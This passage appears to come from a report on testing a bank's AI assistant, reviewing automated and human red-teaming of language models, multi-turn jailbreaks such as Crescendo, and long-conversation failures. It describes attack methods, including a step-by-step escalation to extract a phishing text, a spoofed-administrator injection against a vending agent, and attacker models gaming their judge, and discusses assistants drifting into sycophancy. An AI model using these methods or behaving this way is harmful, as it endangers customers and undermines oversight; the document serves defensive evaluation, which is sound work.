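Nasr and colleagues built a search attack on the same principle, with a grid based on the prompts' length and diversity. Gemini 2.5 Pro read a sample of earlier attempts with their scores and wrote new ones, eight at a time, up to a limit of 800 queries. The researchers used this search and other adaptive methods to attack 12 published defences, most of which had originally reported attack success rates near zero. The adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of them. One of the defences, Spotlighting, marks text in the prompt so the model can tell trusted material from untrusted. Fixed attacks had succeeded as little as 1 per cent of the time against defences of this kind, while the search succeeded more than 95 per cent of the time.

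They doubt that the choice of evolutionary algorithm matters much, because a simpler version with a single store of prompts did only slightly worse in a few settings. If they are right, a buyer should ask a supplier about the query limit, the feedback the attacker receives and the model that writes the prompts before asking which algorithm it uses.

More recent work searches over strategies as well as individual prompts. *AutoRISE* discovers its strategies once and then tries them on further models for $1 to $3 per model, whereas PAIR has to search again for every model. *AutoPI* (2026) works through a taxonomy of prompt-injection techniques and needs no training. In its paper's own comparison, it uses about 0.6 seconds of GPU time per attempt, while the rival PIMiner uses about 14, mostly because PIMiner's attacker writes about ten thousand tokens each time. These figures are per attempt,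 so a slower attacker could still use less GPU time per fault found if it succeeded in fewer attempts.

### Attackers trained by reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning changes the attacking model itself, whereas the methods above change only its prompts. The model writes an attack and receives a reward if the judge scores the attack as successful. A training algorithm then adjusts the model's weights so that rewarded attacks become more likely.

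A small model can learn to attack a much larger one. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) describes training a 7-billion-parameter model to attack OpenAI's GPT-4.1. On a standard set of harmful requests, its single-message attacks succeeded 72.5 per cent of the time, up from about 16 per cent before training. A model given the same instructions, with its refusals removed but no training in attacks, succeeded 14 per cent of the time. Willingness to write attacks evidently isn't enough, and most of the gain came from practice against a target.

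OpenAI's GPT-Red, described by Wallace and colleagues, is the largest published example. It uses self-play, in which the attacker and several defending models learn at the same time. In each round, the software picks a task, such as searching the web, and a place where an outsider could plausibly insert text, such as one search result. The attacker tries drafts on the defender and submits a final version. An attack earns no reward if automated checks find that it broke the rules, for example by editing something a real outsider couldn't reach. Otherwise, the attacker earns a reward if the attack works, and the defender earns one if it resists and finishes its original task. Training used a similar amount of computing power to the reinforcement-learning stage of OpenAI's recent commercial models, so few other organisations could repeat it.

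OpenAI also used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. When GPT-Red then attacked that model in unfamiliar scenarios, fewer than 4 per cent of its attempts succeeded. This is an improvement, but OpenAI built both models and ran the test. An attacker trained elsewhere might find weaknesses that neither model encountered in training.

Trained attackers also exploit flaws in their judge. In one experiment by Nasr and colleagues, the attacker learned to repeat a string many times because the target then tended to echo it. This raised the score without revealing anything about the defence, so the researchers checked their reported successes by hand.

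### What garak and PyRIT automate

A bank can use open-source tools instead of programming these loops itself. Two well-known ones are garak, from NVIDIA, and PyRIT, from Microsoft. garak works much like a vulnerability scanner. It has a catalogue of probes, each of which sends prompts aimed at a known weakness, and detectors that score the replies. The operator connects it to a model, chooses probes and receives failure rates for each. This is a quick way to start, but the catalogue covers general weaknesses and doesn't test for violations of the bank's own rules.

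PyRIT is closer to a box of parts. Lopez Munoz, Minnich and colleagues (2024), in *PyRIT*, describe six components:

- Datasets hold stored prompts and templates.
- Converters rewrite a prompt, for example by translating it or encoding it in Base64.
- Targets connect the tool to a model or another system.
- Scorers judge the replies.
- Memory records each exchange, including the prompt before and after conversion.
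- Orchestrators combine the other parts into an attack. The 2024 version included PAIR, TAP and GCG.

One of their demonstrations shows how much work the operator still has to do. The target was Gandalf, an online game by the security company Lakera in which players try to get a chatbot to reveal a password at each of ten increasingly difficult levels. The team wrote a connector for the game, a scorer to recognise a revealed password, and a description of the objective with suggested tactics. GPT-4o then wrote the attacks and obtained the passwords for the first four levels.

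For the bank assistant, the operator would have to write code that logs in to a test account, opens a new conversation for each attempt and deletes the notes saved from the last one. She would also have to write the goals and a scorer that recognises investment advice. This work is not very difficult, but it determines what the ASR measures, and both tools need someone who knows the product to do it. Lopez Munoz's team at Microsoft had used PyRIT in more than 100 operations by 2024, which suggests that specialists can manage the preparation.

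### Do automated attacks beat human testers?

Mulla, Dawson and colleagues (2025), in *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*, analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users of Crucible, a website where people attack language models in set challenges. They report a success rate of 69.5 per cent for automated work and 47.6 per cent for manual work. Each rate is the share of user–challenge pairs in which the user eventually solved the challenge, counting one pair for each challenge a user tried. The success rate for a single prompt was only 1.97 per cent.

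Only 347 pairs, about 5 per cent of the total, involved any automation. Mulla and colleagues counted 187 of these as automated even though the user had also worked by hand. Purely automated pairs succeeded 76.9 per cent of the time, and mixed ones 63.1 per cent. The researchers still recommend combining human ideas with automated variation. The advice is sensible, but their figures don't directly support it. People may have mixed methods mainly when they were stuck, which could explain the lower success rate.

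The two groups' tasks were not comparable, because users chose their own challenges and methods. Mulla and colleagues acknowledge that people had little reason to automate a problem they could solve in minutes. On the challenge called popcorn, where the model guarded a database table, 85 per cent of users automated, while on most others fewer than one in ten did. Comparing users within the same challenge removes this problem, and automation still had the higher solve rate in 25 of the 30 challenges. But many of those comparisons include only a handful of users who automated, and people who can write an attack script are probably already more skilled and more persistent.

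The classification itself also made the groups differ, because it began by labelling sessions of more than 1,000 requests as automated and those of ten or fewer as manual. Automated sessions averaged 472.5 attempts and manual ones 8.0, so part of the measured advantage of automation comes from trying more often. One automated session on popcorn failed 613 times before a request with a slightly misspelt table name obtained the protected data. Few people would have continued that long by hand. Many of the targets were also old models, such as GPT-3.5, so the exact percentages are a poor guide to current products.

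Nasr and colleagues reached an apparently opposite result. They ran a competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes, and compared people with their search attack on 29 scenarios that both had attempted. Together, the participants solved all 29, while the search solved 69 per cent. However, a scenario counted as solved by the participants if any one of them succeeded, while the search had a single run of at most 800 queries. Of the three people who attempted all 29 scenarios, the best solved 75 per cent and the other two did worse than the search. A single automated run was roughly as good as a strong individual and much worse than a large crowd.

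In the newest comparison, OpenAI reports that the automated system GPT-Red succeeded on 84 per cent of scenarios from an earlier prompt-injection contest, against 13 per cent for human testers, with GPT-5.1 as the target. Wallace and colleagues compare average success rates, whereas Nasr and colleagues' competition credited the humans with a whole scenario if any one participant succeeded. GPT-Red could also test its drafts on the defending model before submitting one. Wallace and colleagues warn in a footnote that the result does not make GPT-Red universally better than people, who may find scenarios or kinds of attack that it would miss.

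*Effective Automation to Support the Human Infrastructure in AI Red Teaming* (2025) criticizes the lack of a standard definition of success in red teaming, and these three studies illustrate the problem. I would still tentatively conclude from them that a strong automated attacker now probably beats a typical human tester when it has a written goal and can query the target freely. However, no outside group has confirmed OpenAI's figures, and none of the studies measured whether people or programs are better at deciding which goals to test.

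### Volume and cheap reruns

The clearest practical benefit of automation is that the bank can repeat a test whenever something changes. It can store every prompt that succeeded, send the whole set overnight after each edit to the system prompt, and compare the results with last week's. A human team could not do this every week at a reasonable price. Replies to the same prompt vary, so the bank should send each one several times.

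Rerunning stored prompts shows whether known attacks work again. If the developers have trained the model or tuned the guardrail on those prompts, the results will improve greatly even if the assistant is no harder to attack. A new search costs more to run but can find attacks that fit the changed product. The bank could rerun the stored prompts after every edit and run a new search before each major release.

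Each batch should also include ordinary requests, because a guardrail that blocked every message would have an attack success rate of zero but be useless to customers. Nasr and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 74 per cent of AgentDojo's legitimate tasks without a defence, but only 39 per cent with a filter from the company Protect AI.

A low attack success rate shows only that the attacker failed within the test's budget. According to Nasr and colleagues, failing to break a defence in testing never proves that it is robust.

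### What automated search misses

An automated attacker tests only the goals on its list. If nobody at the bank thought of a customer talking the assistant into promising a refund, the attacker won't test for it and the report won't mention it. The operator can use a language model to suggest more goals, which helps with familiar harms, but a model that hasn't been given the bank's complaints is likely to miss problems specific to the bank.

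The number of successes can also exaggerate what a test has found. OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* notes that automated attackers often repeat known strategies or produce new ones that don't work. In Wallace and colleagues' early training runs with one defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks. Training against many defenders with different strengths reduced the problem. Forty successful prompts against the bank assistant might all be versions of one role-play trick, and one repair might stop them all. The tester should group successes by method before reporting them, so that a long list of near-copies isn't mistaken for broad coverage.

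Business rules are a further difficulty. Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari (2026), in *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security*, use a banking chatbot to argue that an attack success rate (ASR) is misleading unless the prompts concern banking. A bank's assistant may refuse every general-purpose prompt about weapons and malware but still break the bank's own rules. For example, the assistant might be allowed to open a dispute only after the customer has confirmed the merchant's name. If a prompt gets it to skip that step, a general-purpose judge will score the attack as a failure because the reply is polite and helpful. The scorer needs the rule in writing, and for actions it is better to check the dispute system's records than the assistant's text.

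Many tests also attack the model without the product's guardrails and tools, which can make attacks either more or less likely to succeed. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that the evaluation in which attacks on GPT-5.6 succeeded less than 4 per cent of the time left out system-level protections, which inflates the success rate compared with real attacks.

GPT-Red's attack on a vending machine in OpenAI's office shows what testing a whole product involves. An AI agent from Andon Labs ran the machine, setting prices, ordering stock and talking to customers in a workplace chat. GPT-Red received a description of the system and a simulation to practise on. It then got the live agent to cut an expensive item's price to $0.50, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50 too, and cancel another customer's order. The attack used false metadata to make its message appear to come from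 a trusted administrator. Testing the model alone could not have exposed this weakness, because the administrator role and the prices are part of the product built around the model.

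## Adversarial conversations over many turns

The bank assistant's refusal of a request at turn one is weak evidence that it will still refuse at turn twenty. An attacker who stays in one conversation can build on the model's own replies, which most of the automated attacks described so far do not do.

### Why an early refusal may not last

The attacker writes part of the transcript that the model continues, so his messages shape its replies. Suppose a fraudster wants a convincing text message that impersonates the invented bank. If he asks for one outright, the assistant refuses. He could instead ask how the bank contacts customers about suspicious payments, and then what such a message usually contains. Next he asks for a sample, saying he wants to help his elderly mother recognise a real one. Finally he asks for a shorter and more urgent version. None of these messages is an obvious request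 for help with fraud, so a guardrail that screens each message separately is unlikely to block any of them. A guardrail that screens the whole conversation is more likely to detect the attempt, but it costs more to run and can also flag customers who really are trying to help a relative.

*MultiBreak* (2026), a collection of multi-turn test dialogues, compares conversations to single hostile prompts with the same kinds of harmful goal. The conversations exposed more failures, and longer ones succeeded more often, although many of their messages looked harmless when sent alone. The single prompts all came from one automated generator, so a stronger generator might have narrowed the gap.

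*A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues, 2025) examines a model's internal representations to explain why multi-turn jailbreaks work. The team used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, and a version of it that other researchers had trained to break off harmful replies, a defence called circuit breakers. In earlier tests, single-prompt attacks on the defended version had succeeded 3.8 per cent of the time on average. Automated conversations of up to ten turns succeeded 54.2 per cent of the time, according to a judge model whose verdicts sometimes differed from the team's.

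They then studied five conversations that had ended in a harmful reply. They trained a classifier on single prompts and their replies to recognise harmful text from the numbers the model computes internally for each token. For each conversation, they gave the model the same final reply several times, each time with more of the preceding turns. As they added turns, the classifier generally labelled fewer of the reply's tokens as harmful, usually with a sharp drop as soon as they included one earlier turn. Only the context differed, so it must have caused the change.

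This could explain why a defence trained on single prompts fails in conversation, since the model no longer represents the reply as the kind of text it learned to avoid. But the evidence is thin. The researchers chose all five conversations because the attack had worked, and a classifier trained on single prompts may be unreliable on conversations.

Another explanation is that the model stays consistent with what it has already conceded. To test this, Bullwinkel and colleagues pasted the whole history into one user message, so that nothing marked the earlier replies as the model's own. The classifier's results were nearly identical, and the attack generally still worked. The text of the earlier replies evidently matters, but whether they are marked as the model's own seems to make little difference.

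### Common strategies and early studies

Cisco sorts multi-turn attacks into five families, which often overlap in practice:

- Gradual escalation starts with a harmless question and moves towards the goal in small steps, as the fraudster did.
- Role-play gives the model a character to play, or gives the user a role in which the request would seem proper.
- Reframing keeps the goal after a refusal but changes the stated reason or the format of the answer.
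- Decomposition splits the goal into parts that look harmless separately, and the attacker reassembles the answers.
- Misdirection keeps the purpose of the conversation vague or misleading.

The best-known form of gradual escalation is Crescendo, which Mark Russinovich, Ahmed Salem and Ronen Eldan of Microsoft published in 2024. Its messages look harmless and refer to the model's previous replies, so the model supplies much of the material for the next step. A person can write the messages by hand, but the researchers also built a version in which a language model writes them.

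Automated versions can also backtrack. If the target refuses, the program returns to an earlier point in the conversation and tries a different message, so the refusal disappears from the context. A customer on the bank's website could do this only if the interface let her edit or delete earlier messages. Whether a test allows backtracking should therefore depend on the product.

In the best-known human study, also from 2024, researchers at the data company Scale AI had people attack defended models over several turns. According to *M2S* (2025), people succeeded on more than 70 per cent of the requests in HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, while automated single-prompt attacks on strong defences had single-digit success rates. These figures are good evidence that the defences were weaker than developers had thought. It is hard to tell from them how much the additional turns mattered,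 because the multi-turn attacks were also made by skilled people instead of a program.

### How the budget and the judge change the score

Automated multi-turn attacks are also not easy to compare. *MT-JailBench* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) ran five of them on 159 HarmBench requests against four models. In a generous setting, each attack used the limits from its original paper, with up to 50 exchanges with the target. In a restricted setting, each had at most ten exchanges and three retries per turn, and could not restart after failing.

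The effect varied widely between attacks. Against GPT-5, an attack called Chain of Attack succeeded on 81.1 per cent of requests in the generous setting and 45.9 per cent in the restricted one. Crescendo succeeded on 24.1 and 24.8 per cent respectively. Chain of Attack's apparent advantage came partly from the number of tries it was allowed.

Changing the judge made an even larger difference. Foot-in-the-Door, which asks for small concessions first, had a 71.1 per cent success rate against GPT-5 when scored by its own judge. When Zhang and colleagues required three judges to agree, the rate for the same conversations was 12.0 per cent. The lower figure may be too low, since a single overly strict judge can rule out a real success. Success is harder to judge in conversations than in single prompts, because a model can refuse the final request after giving most of the answer in earlier turns.

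With ten exchanges, and when success required all the judges to agree, Chain of Attack's success rate against GPT-5 fell to 11.3 per cent. Crescendo's rate was 18.3 per cent, and X-Teaming, in which several models plan and revise the conversation, had the highest at 25.2 per cent. The bank can therefore learn very little from a supplier's multi-turn success rate unless the supplier also reports the number of exchanges and the judge used.

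### Cisco's study of fifteen closed models

Conley and Chang's study of commercial models, published in May 2026, is unusually large. It covers fifteen closed-weight models and configurations from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI. Each received 2,006 single prompts, for a total of 30,090. The multi-turn part consisted of 6,986 attacks in 1,456 conversations, or about 466 attacks and 97 conversations per model. The attacker could adapt its messages across turns.

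The attack success rate ranged from 2.19 to 64.91 per cent on single prompts and from 7.89 to 88.30 per cent over several turns. The table shows nine of the fifteen, ordered by single-prompt rate.

| Model | ASR, single prompts (%) | ASR, multi-turn attacks (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19 | 11.16 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74 | 24.68 |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.74 | 23.50 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10 | 73.35 |
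| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 23.98 | 43.47 |
| Nova 2 Lite | 34.05 | 7.89 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.15 | 88.30 |
| Nova Lite | 63.61 | 28.87 |
| Nova Micro | 64.91 | 30.85 |

The other six (four Claude models and two smaller versions of GPT-5.4) had multi-turn rates between 12 and 17 per cent. The two rates differed by more than 15 percentage points for eight of the fifteen models, and Conley and Chang propose that a gap this large should trigger a review before release.

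A buyer can't infer how well a model resists multi-turn attacks from its single-prompt results. GPT-5.4 did much better than Nova 2 Lite on the single prompts, so the bank would choose GPT-5.4 if it had only those results. But multi-turn attacks succeeded least often against Nova 2 Lite out of all fifteen models, at about a third of the rate for GPT-5.4.

It is much less clear that conversation caused the differences between the columns. Conley and Chang call the evaluation "paired", but they never state that the single prompts and the conversations pursued the same objectives, and the reported categories differ. Hate speech, profanity and specialised advice had the highest rates among the single prompts, while the multi-turn results include categories such as murder and prompt extraction. The techniques may also have differed. The most successful type of single prompt, called "Imposter AI",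 worked 37.50 per cent of the time across all models. If Nova 2 Lite is especially weak against such templates and the conversations seldom used them, its score would fall in the conversations even if the model were no better at resisting persistence. This is speculation, but the published design does not rule it out.

The comparison between the two Grok configurations is stronger, because both faced the same tests. With reasoning switched on, the model writes out intermediate steps before it replies. Multi-turn ASR was 88.30 per cent with reasoning off and 43.47 per cent with it on. Single-prompt ASR fell less, from 34.15 to 23.98 per cent. The cause of these differences is unknown, and one pair of configurations is too little evidence for a general rule about reasoning. But a bank that switched reasoning off to get faster replies would have good reason to repeat its safety tests.

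Attack success depended more on the model than on the strategy. Averaged over all models, the family of strategies with the lowest success rate was gradual escalation, at 20.04 per cent, and the one with the highest was role-play, at 29.89 per cent. Within every family, the success rates for the most and least vulnerable models differed by at least 79 percentage points.

The unit of counting is also unclear, because the conversations contained about five attacks each and Conley and Chang do not explain where one attack ends and the next begins. A rate of 24.68 per cent could mean that every attack succeeded in about a quarter of GPT-5.4's conversations, or that one attack succeeded in nearly every conversation. The difference would matter to the bank, since a fraudster needs only one usable reply. Attacks in the same conversation are also probably not independent, so the 6,986 attacks provide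 less information than the same number of independent attacks would.

The rates do not estimate how often real attacks succeed. Cisco's researchers tested bare models and chose prompts partly because they had worked well before. The labels came from an existing mix of automated and human review, and the researchers did not recheck them for this study. The recommendations should be treated with care because Cisco sells protection for AI systems and mentions that product in its summary of the study. That commercial interest would not explain why Amazon's three models did better in conversation.

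The evidence partly supports Cisco's broader conclusion that multi-turn vulnerability is a "structural property" of current models. In its earlier study of eight open-weight models, multi-turn attacks succeeded two to ten times as often as single prompts. All fifteen closed models were also vulnerable to some multi-turn attacks. But three of the fifteen did much worse on single prompts than on multi-turn attacks, so the evidence does not support a general rule that more turns produce more failures.

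### The same cases on newer models

In *Alignment Is Local*, An, Cai and colleagues (2026) tested newer models and did use the same harmful cases for single requests and for conversations. The models, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.6 Sol and Qwen3.7-Plus, acted as agents that operate a phone for the user. For each of 43 cases, such as reading out a stranger's private details, the team prepared four single requests and two chains of four messages. The model saw the phone's screen each time. Two researchers checked every verdict of the automated judge.

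With a short safety instruction in the system prompt, the attack success rate on Claude Opus 4.8 rose from 23.8 per cent for single requests to 44.2 per cent for chains. It rose from 14.5 to 34.9 per cent on GPT-5.6 Sol and from 37.2 to 58.1 per cent on Qwen3.7-Plus. Without the instruction, chains also raised the rates for Claude and GPT by about 20 points, while Qwen already failed 76.7 per cent of single requests, which left little room for an increase.

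These results remove one doubt about Cisco's comparison, but repeated chances alone could still account for the higher success rate in chains. A chain counts as a success if the dialogue as a whole advances the harmful goal, so the attacker has four chances instead of one. If each message had an independent 14.5 per cent chance of succeeding against GPT-5.6 Sol, the chance of at least one success in four would be 1 − 0.855⁴, or about 47 per cent. If the outcome depended entirely on the case, four tries would still give 14.5 per cent. The observed 34.9 per cent lies between these figures, though the calculation is rough because not every message in a chain is a complete attempt. To separate the effect of repeated chances from that of the conversation itself, the researchers would also have needed to send each chain's four messages in four new conversations.

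For the bank, the distinction between repetition and escalation matters more for choosing a fix than for assessing the risk, because a customer who gets four attempts poses a risk either way. If repetition is the cause, limiting retries would help, whereas a guardrail that examines the accumulated conversation would be a better response to escalation.

An and colleagues also compared open requests with disguised ones that never named the harmful goal. Disguised single requests succeeded more often on all three models when the safety instruction was present, but had no consistent advantage without it. The researchers infer that such an instruction works mainly when the user names what it forbids. The pattern is plausible, but for Claude and GPT the advantage with the instruction was 3.5 percentage points, or three requests out of 86.

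### Fifty-one replies to a persistent user

In *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, Salmani and Lewis (2026) ran conversations much longer than four turns with three open-weight models: OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, Meta's Llama-3.2-3B and Google's Gemma-4-26B. They used two harmful requests, one for specialised medical advice and one for information about building weapons. A second copy of each model played a user who kept pursuing the request. Another model, Llama Guard 4, labelled every reply safe or unsafe.

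Salmani and Lewis measure length by "depth", which counts each message separately. The opening request is depth 0, the first reply is depth 1, and depth 101 is the fifty-first reply. In the short experiment, the model wrote two alternative replies at each step and the simulated user wrote two follow-ups to each. This produced 2,048 possible conversations by depth 11, the sixth reply, and they repeated the process ten times. The number of branches doubles at every step, so they could not continue this way to depth 101. For the long experiment, they instead ran 2,500 unbranched conversations for each model and request.

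| Model and request | Safe, first reply (%) | Safe, sixth reply (%) | Safe, fifty-first reply (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, medical | 90 | 46 | 28 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, weapons | 100 | 55 | 38 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, medical | 100 | 43 | 22 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, weapons | 100 | 61 | 44 |
| Gemma-4-26B, medical | 85 | 38 | 15 |
| Gemma-4-26B, weapons | 100 | 52 | 36 |

In all six rows, at least two thirds of the total fall happened by the sixth reply. A tester with a small budget would therefore find much of the problem in six-turn conversations, at least for requests like these. The remaining fall is large enough to matter, especially for Gemma.

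The first-reply figures are less precise than the others because they come from only 20 replies (two alternatives in each of ten repetitions), so 85 per cent is 17 replies. Even so, an error of a few replies could not explain a fall from 85 to 15 per cent. The same starting figures appear in the long experiment's results, which suggests that Salmani and Lewis reused them.

The percentages describe replies at a given point, not whole conversations. The share of conversations that ever went wrong must be at least as high as the share of unsafe replies at any one point. Suppose a model had a 10 per cent chance of giving its first unsafe reply at each turn, and every later reply was also unsafe. About 53 per cent of conversations would still be safe at the sixth reply, but fewer than 1 per cent at the fifty-first. The measured rates of safe replies levelled off well above that, so either the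 models sometimes recovered or some conversations were much more resistant than others. Salmani and Lewis recommend measuring the time to the first unsafe reply and the recovery afterwards, which would help to distinguish these possibilities.

### The judge and the simulated user

All these figures depend on labels from Llama Guard 4, which no human reviewer or second classifier checked. Medical advice is hard to label because the line between general information and advice that only a clinician should give is unclear. Llama Guard might also label an evasive reply as unsafe because of the forty hostile messages before it. Salmani and Lewis acknowledge this possibility and mention a comparison of scores with and without the earlier conversation, but do not report its results. The omission is serious because a classifier that became stricter as conversations grew would produce the same downward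 curve as a model that became less safe.

The choice of simulated user is easier to defend. Salmani and Lewis gave both roles to the same model, so a highly capable attacker was not simply overpowering a weaker target. However, each target then faced a different attacker, so the table can't be used to rank the three models. The attackers had also been trained to avoid harmful content, and a purpose-built attacker might have succeeded sooner.

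In one of the long experiments, Llama Guard labelled more and more of the simulated user's messages as safe, while the assistant's replies continued to get worse. Salmani and Lewis take this as evidence that the assistant was responding to the conversation history and not only to the latest message. I think they are probably right, but the labels don't establish that the simulated user was applying less pressure. A message such as "and how much of that each day?" looks harmless to a classifier but can still advance the user's original goal.

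### Length or pressure?

Salmani and Lewis state that they have not shown that length alone causes the fall. As a conversation continues, the number of turns, the repeated demands and the model's own concessions all increase together. They suggest two possible mechanisms: models attend unevenly to different parts of a long text, and they tend to accommodate a user's stated position.

*When Refusals Fail* (Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence of how length affects refusals when nobody argues with the model or repeats the request. The researchers gave AI agents harmful tasks and padded the prompt with up to 200,000 tokens of irrelevant text. GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate rose from about 5 to about 40 per cent when the padding was random tokens, and GPT-5's stayed very high. Grok 4 Fast's fell from about 80 per cent to about 10 per cent according to the paper's abstract,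 but to half the starting rate according to its results.

GPT-4.1-nano's performance on harmless tasks fell by half over the same range, so a higher refusal rate was not necessarily safer behaviour. Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that something other than safety training triggered some of the refusals. The padding was also very unlike a conversation, but if length alone had a strong effect, it should have pushed the models in the same direction, and it did not. The consistent fall in Salmani and Lewis's results is therefore more likely to come from the content of the conversations than from their length, though the two studies used different models.

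*Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) splits 100 harmful requests into fragments and ends with the same neutral question each time. It adds no unrelated text, 16,000 tokens of it or 64,000, and changes nothing else between the three versions. A similar test of the bank assistant could help separate the effect of length from the effect of pressure. It could place a forbidden request at turn one, after fifty turns of ordinary banking questions, and after fifty turns of pressure. If the assistant gave way only in the last case, length would not be the main cause.

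Training can also make refusals less likely to weaken under pressure. In *SaFeR-Steer*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained two small image-and-text models against an attacker that adapted to their replies. Average safety scores on multi-turn tests rose from 12.55 to 55.58 for the smaller model and from 24.66 to 64.89 for the larger, which still leaves plenty of room for failure. The researchers built the test dialogues with much the same process as the training dialogues, so the improvement may be smaller against an unfamiliar attacker.

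### Scripts, people and models as attackers

A tester can script all the user's messages in advance, have a person conduct the conversation, or have a language model do it. Scripts cost the least and let the tester send exactly the same messages to two versions of a product, but they can't react to the model's replies. For example, a third message thanking the bank assistant for a sample text and asking for a shorter one makes no sense if the assistant refused to write the sample. The attack then fails because the script no longer fits the conversation, and the tester may record this as good behaviour by the model.

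In the controlled comparison by Zhang and colleagues, Crescendo and X-Teaming, the two attacks that wrote each message in response to the conversation, had the highest success rates on almost every model. The attacks also differed in other ways, so this does not prove that adapting to the conversation raised the success rates, but it would be surprising if it had no effect. An and colleagues describe their success rates as lower bounds because they used prepared chains of messages, which did not adapt to the model's replies.

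People are the most realistic attackers if the tester chooses suitable ones. A former call-centre employee would know which excuses customers give and which procedures staff bend, and is more likely than a general-purpose attacking model to think of the story about the elderly mother. But *M2S* describes expert human attacks as slow and expensive. At half an hour per conversation, a person can complete about fifteen in a working day, enough to find weaknesses but not to measure how often they occur.

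Using a model as the attacker costs less than using a person, but the cost of a conversation still grows faster than its number of turns. Suppose each turn with the bank assistant adds 300 tokens. Fifty separate one-turn attempts require the model to process 15,000 tokens, while one fifty-turn conversation requires 382,500 because the software resends the transcript at every turn. The supplier may charge less for repeated text, but the attacking model also has to process the history, as does a judge that scores the whole conversation.

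A simulated attacker may also behave unlike any customer. It never gets tired or bored, and it may stop pursuing its goal, refuse to continue or write like a chatbot. The tester should read a sample of the transcripts before trusting the score. The bank could sensibly have a few people look for weaknesses, then give their most successful approaches to a model that tries many variations, and keep the conversations in which an attack succeeded.

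Those stored conversations are harder to reuse than stored prompts because an updated model may reply differently at turn two and make the remaining user messages irrelevant. One solution is to save both sides of the transcript, give the new version everything up to the last user message, and score only its reply. This is quick and repeatable, and Bullwinkel and colleagues found that a pasted history has nearly the same effect as a real one, which suggests that the test would be reasonably faithful. However, it tests only whether the new version would comply with the last request after the old version's concessions. The bank would still need new conversations to find out whether the new version would make those concessions itself.

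## Long conversations with ordinary users

Most customers of the invented bank never try to trick its assistant. They ask about a fee, return a week later with a worse problem, and tend to believe its answers. The assistant can still fail them in several ways.

### How a conversation goes wrong without an attacker

The simplest failure is a forgotten instruction. A customer says at turn three that the bank must write to her by post because her husband reads her email, and at turn thirty the assistant emails her. The software may have cut her message because the transcript no longer fitted into the context, or the message may still be there but have too little influence on the reply. A tester can find out which by reading the exact text the model received. The bank's rules in the system prompt are rarely cut, but they can lose influence in the same way.

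A model can also agree with the user more and more, a tendency researchers call sycophancy. If a customer keeps insisting that a merchant cheated her, the assistant may move from "possible" to "likely" to "clearly fraud" without any new evidence. This does more damage when the belief comes from panic or illness. Suppose a customer thinks bank staff are watching her spending to punish her. It is kind to tell her once that this must feel frightening, but ten such replies that never question the belief come close to confirming it. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026) calls this a vulnerability-amplifying interaction loop, in which each reply looks supportive in isolation but the replies together strengthen the thought or habit that makes the user vulnerable.

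A user can become emotionally dependent on an assistant that answers patiently at two in the morning, for example if it becomes the only one she tells about her debts. In a crisis, the assistant can miss the signs of danger, or recognise them and still respond badly. A product with memory can also save a mistake and repeat it in later sessions.

Two physicists, Johnson and Huo (2026), have tried to predict when such a change will happen. *Competition for attention predicts good-to-bad tipping in AI* derives a formula for the point at which output tips from good to bad, based on how the conversation so far relates mathematically to each kind of output. In one example, a model's answer about vaccines or self-harm depends on what the user has already asked about the shape of the Earth. *Fusion-fission forecasts when AI will shift to undesirable behavior* (2026) recalculates the forecast after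 every turn and reports that the formula works on models from GPT-2 up to Pythia-12B. Those models are old, fairly small and lack a commercial assistant's safety training, so the bank still has to run long test conversations.

### A task told in pieces

Some of the best controlled evidence on ordinary multi-turn use is about competence rather than safety. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) took 600 instructions for tasks such as writing code, querying a database and solving school arithmetic, and split each into pieces. The first piece stated the general aim, and each later piece added a fact. A simulated user revealed at most one piece per turn. They ran each instruction ten times per setting on 15 models, for more than 200,000 conversations.

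Scores averaged 39 per cent lower when the model received the instruction in pieces over a conversation than when it received the whole instruction at once. GPT-4.1's score fell from 93.0 to 46.0 on database queries and from 91.7 to 70.7 on arithmetic. To check whether splitting the instructions had damaged them, Laban and colleagues also sent all the pieces in a single message. Scores then averaged 95.1 per cent of those for the original instructions, so most of the loss came from spreading the task over a conversation. The 39 per cent figure is an average of relative falls, not percentage points. Laban and colleagues also describe the effect as a fall from 90 to 65 per cent, which is 25 points, or 28 per cent in relative terms.

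The models' results also became much less predictable. For each instruction, the researchers recorded the 90th-percentile score over the ten runs, which they call aptitude, and the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles, which they call unreliability. Aptitude fell by 16 per cent, while unreliability rose by 112 per cent. The models could often still do the task, but whether they succeeded depended heavily on how the conversation had gone. They tended to answer before they had all the facts, fill the gaps with guesses and build on their own wrong answers. They also gave too much weight to the first and last turns and too little to the middle, which is how a customer's instruction about post could be overlooked.

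Setting the temperature to zero made little difference. Repeating all the earlier facts at every turn raised GPT-4o's average score from 59.1 to 65.3, still far below the 93.0 it scored when given complete instructions. The bank could have its software resend a list of confirmed facts at each turn, but the gain would probably be modest.

These models date from 2025 or earlier, so the percentages may not apply to current ones. Few customers also reveal exactly one fact per turn. Laban and colleagues still think they underestimated the problem, because their simulated users never strayed from the subject and always gave enough information in the end. The bank can use the same design by giving its assistant a customer's problem once in a single message and once over six turns.

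### How to build the test

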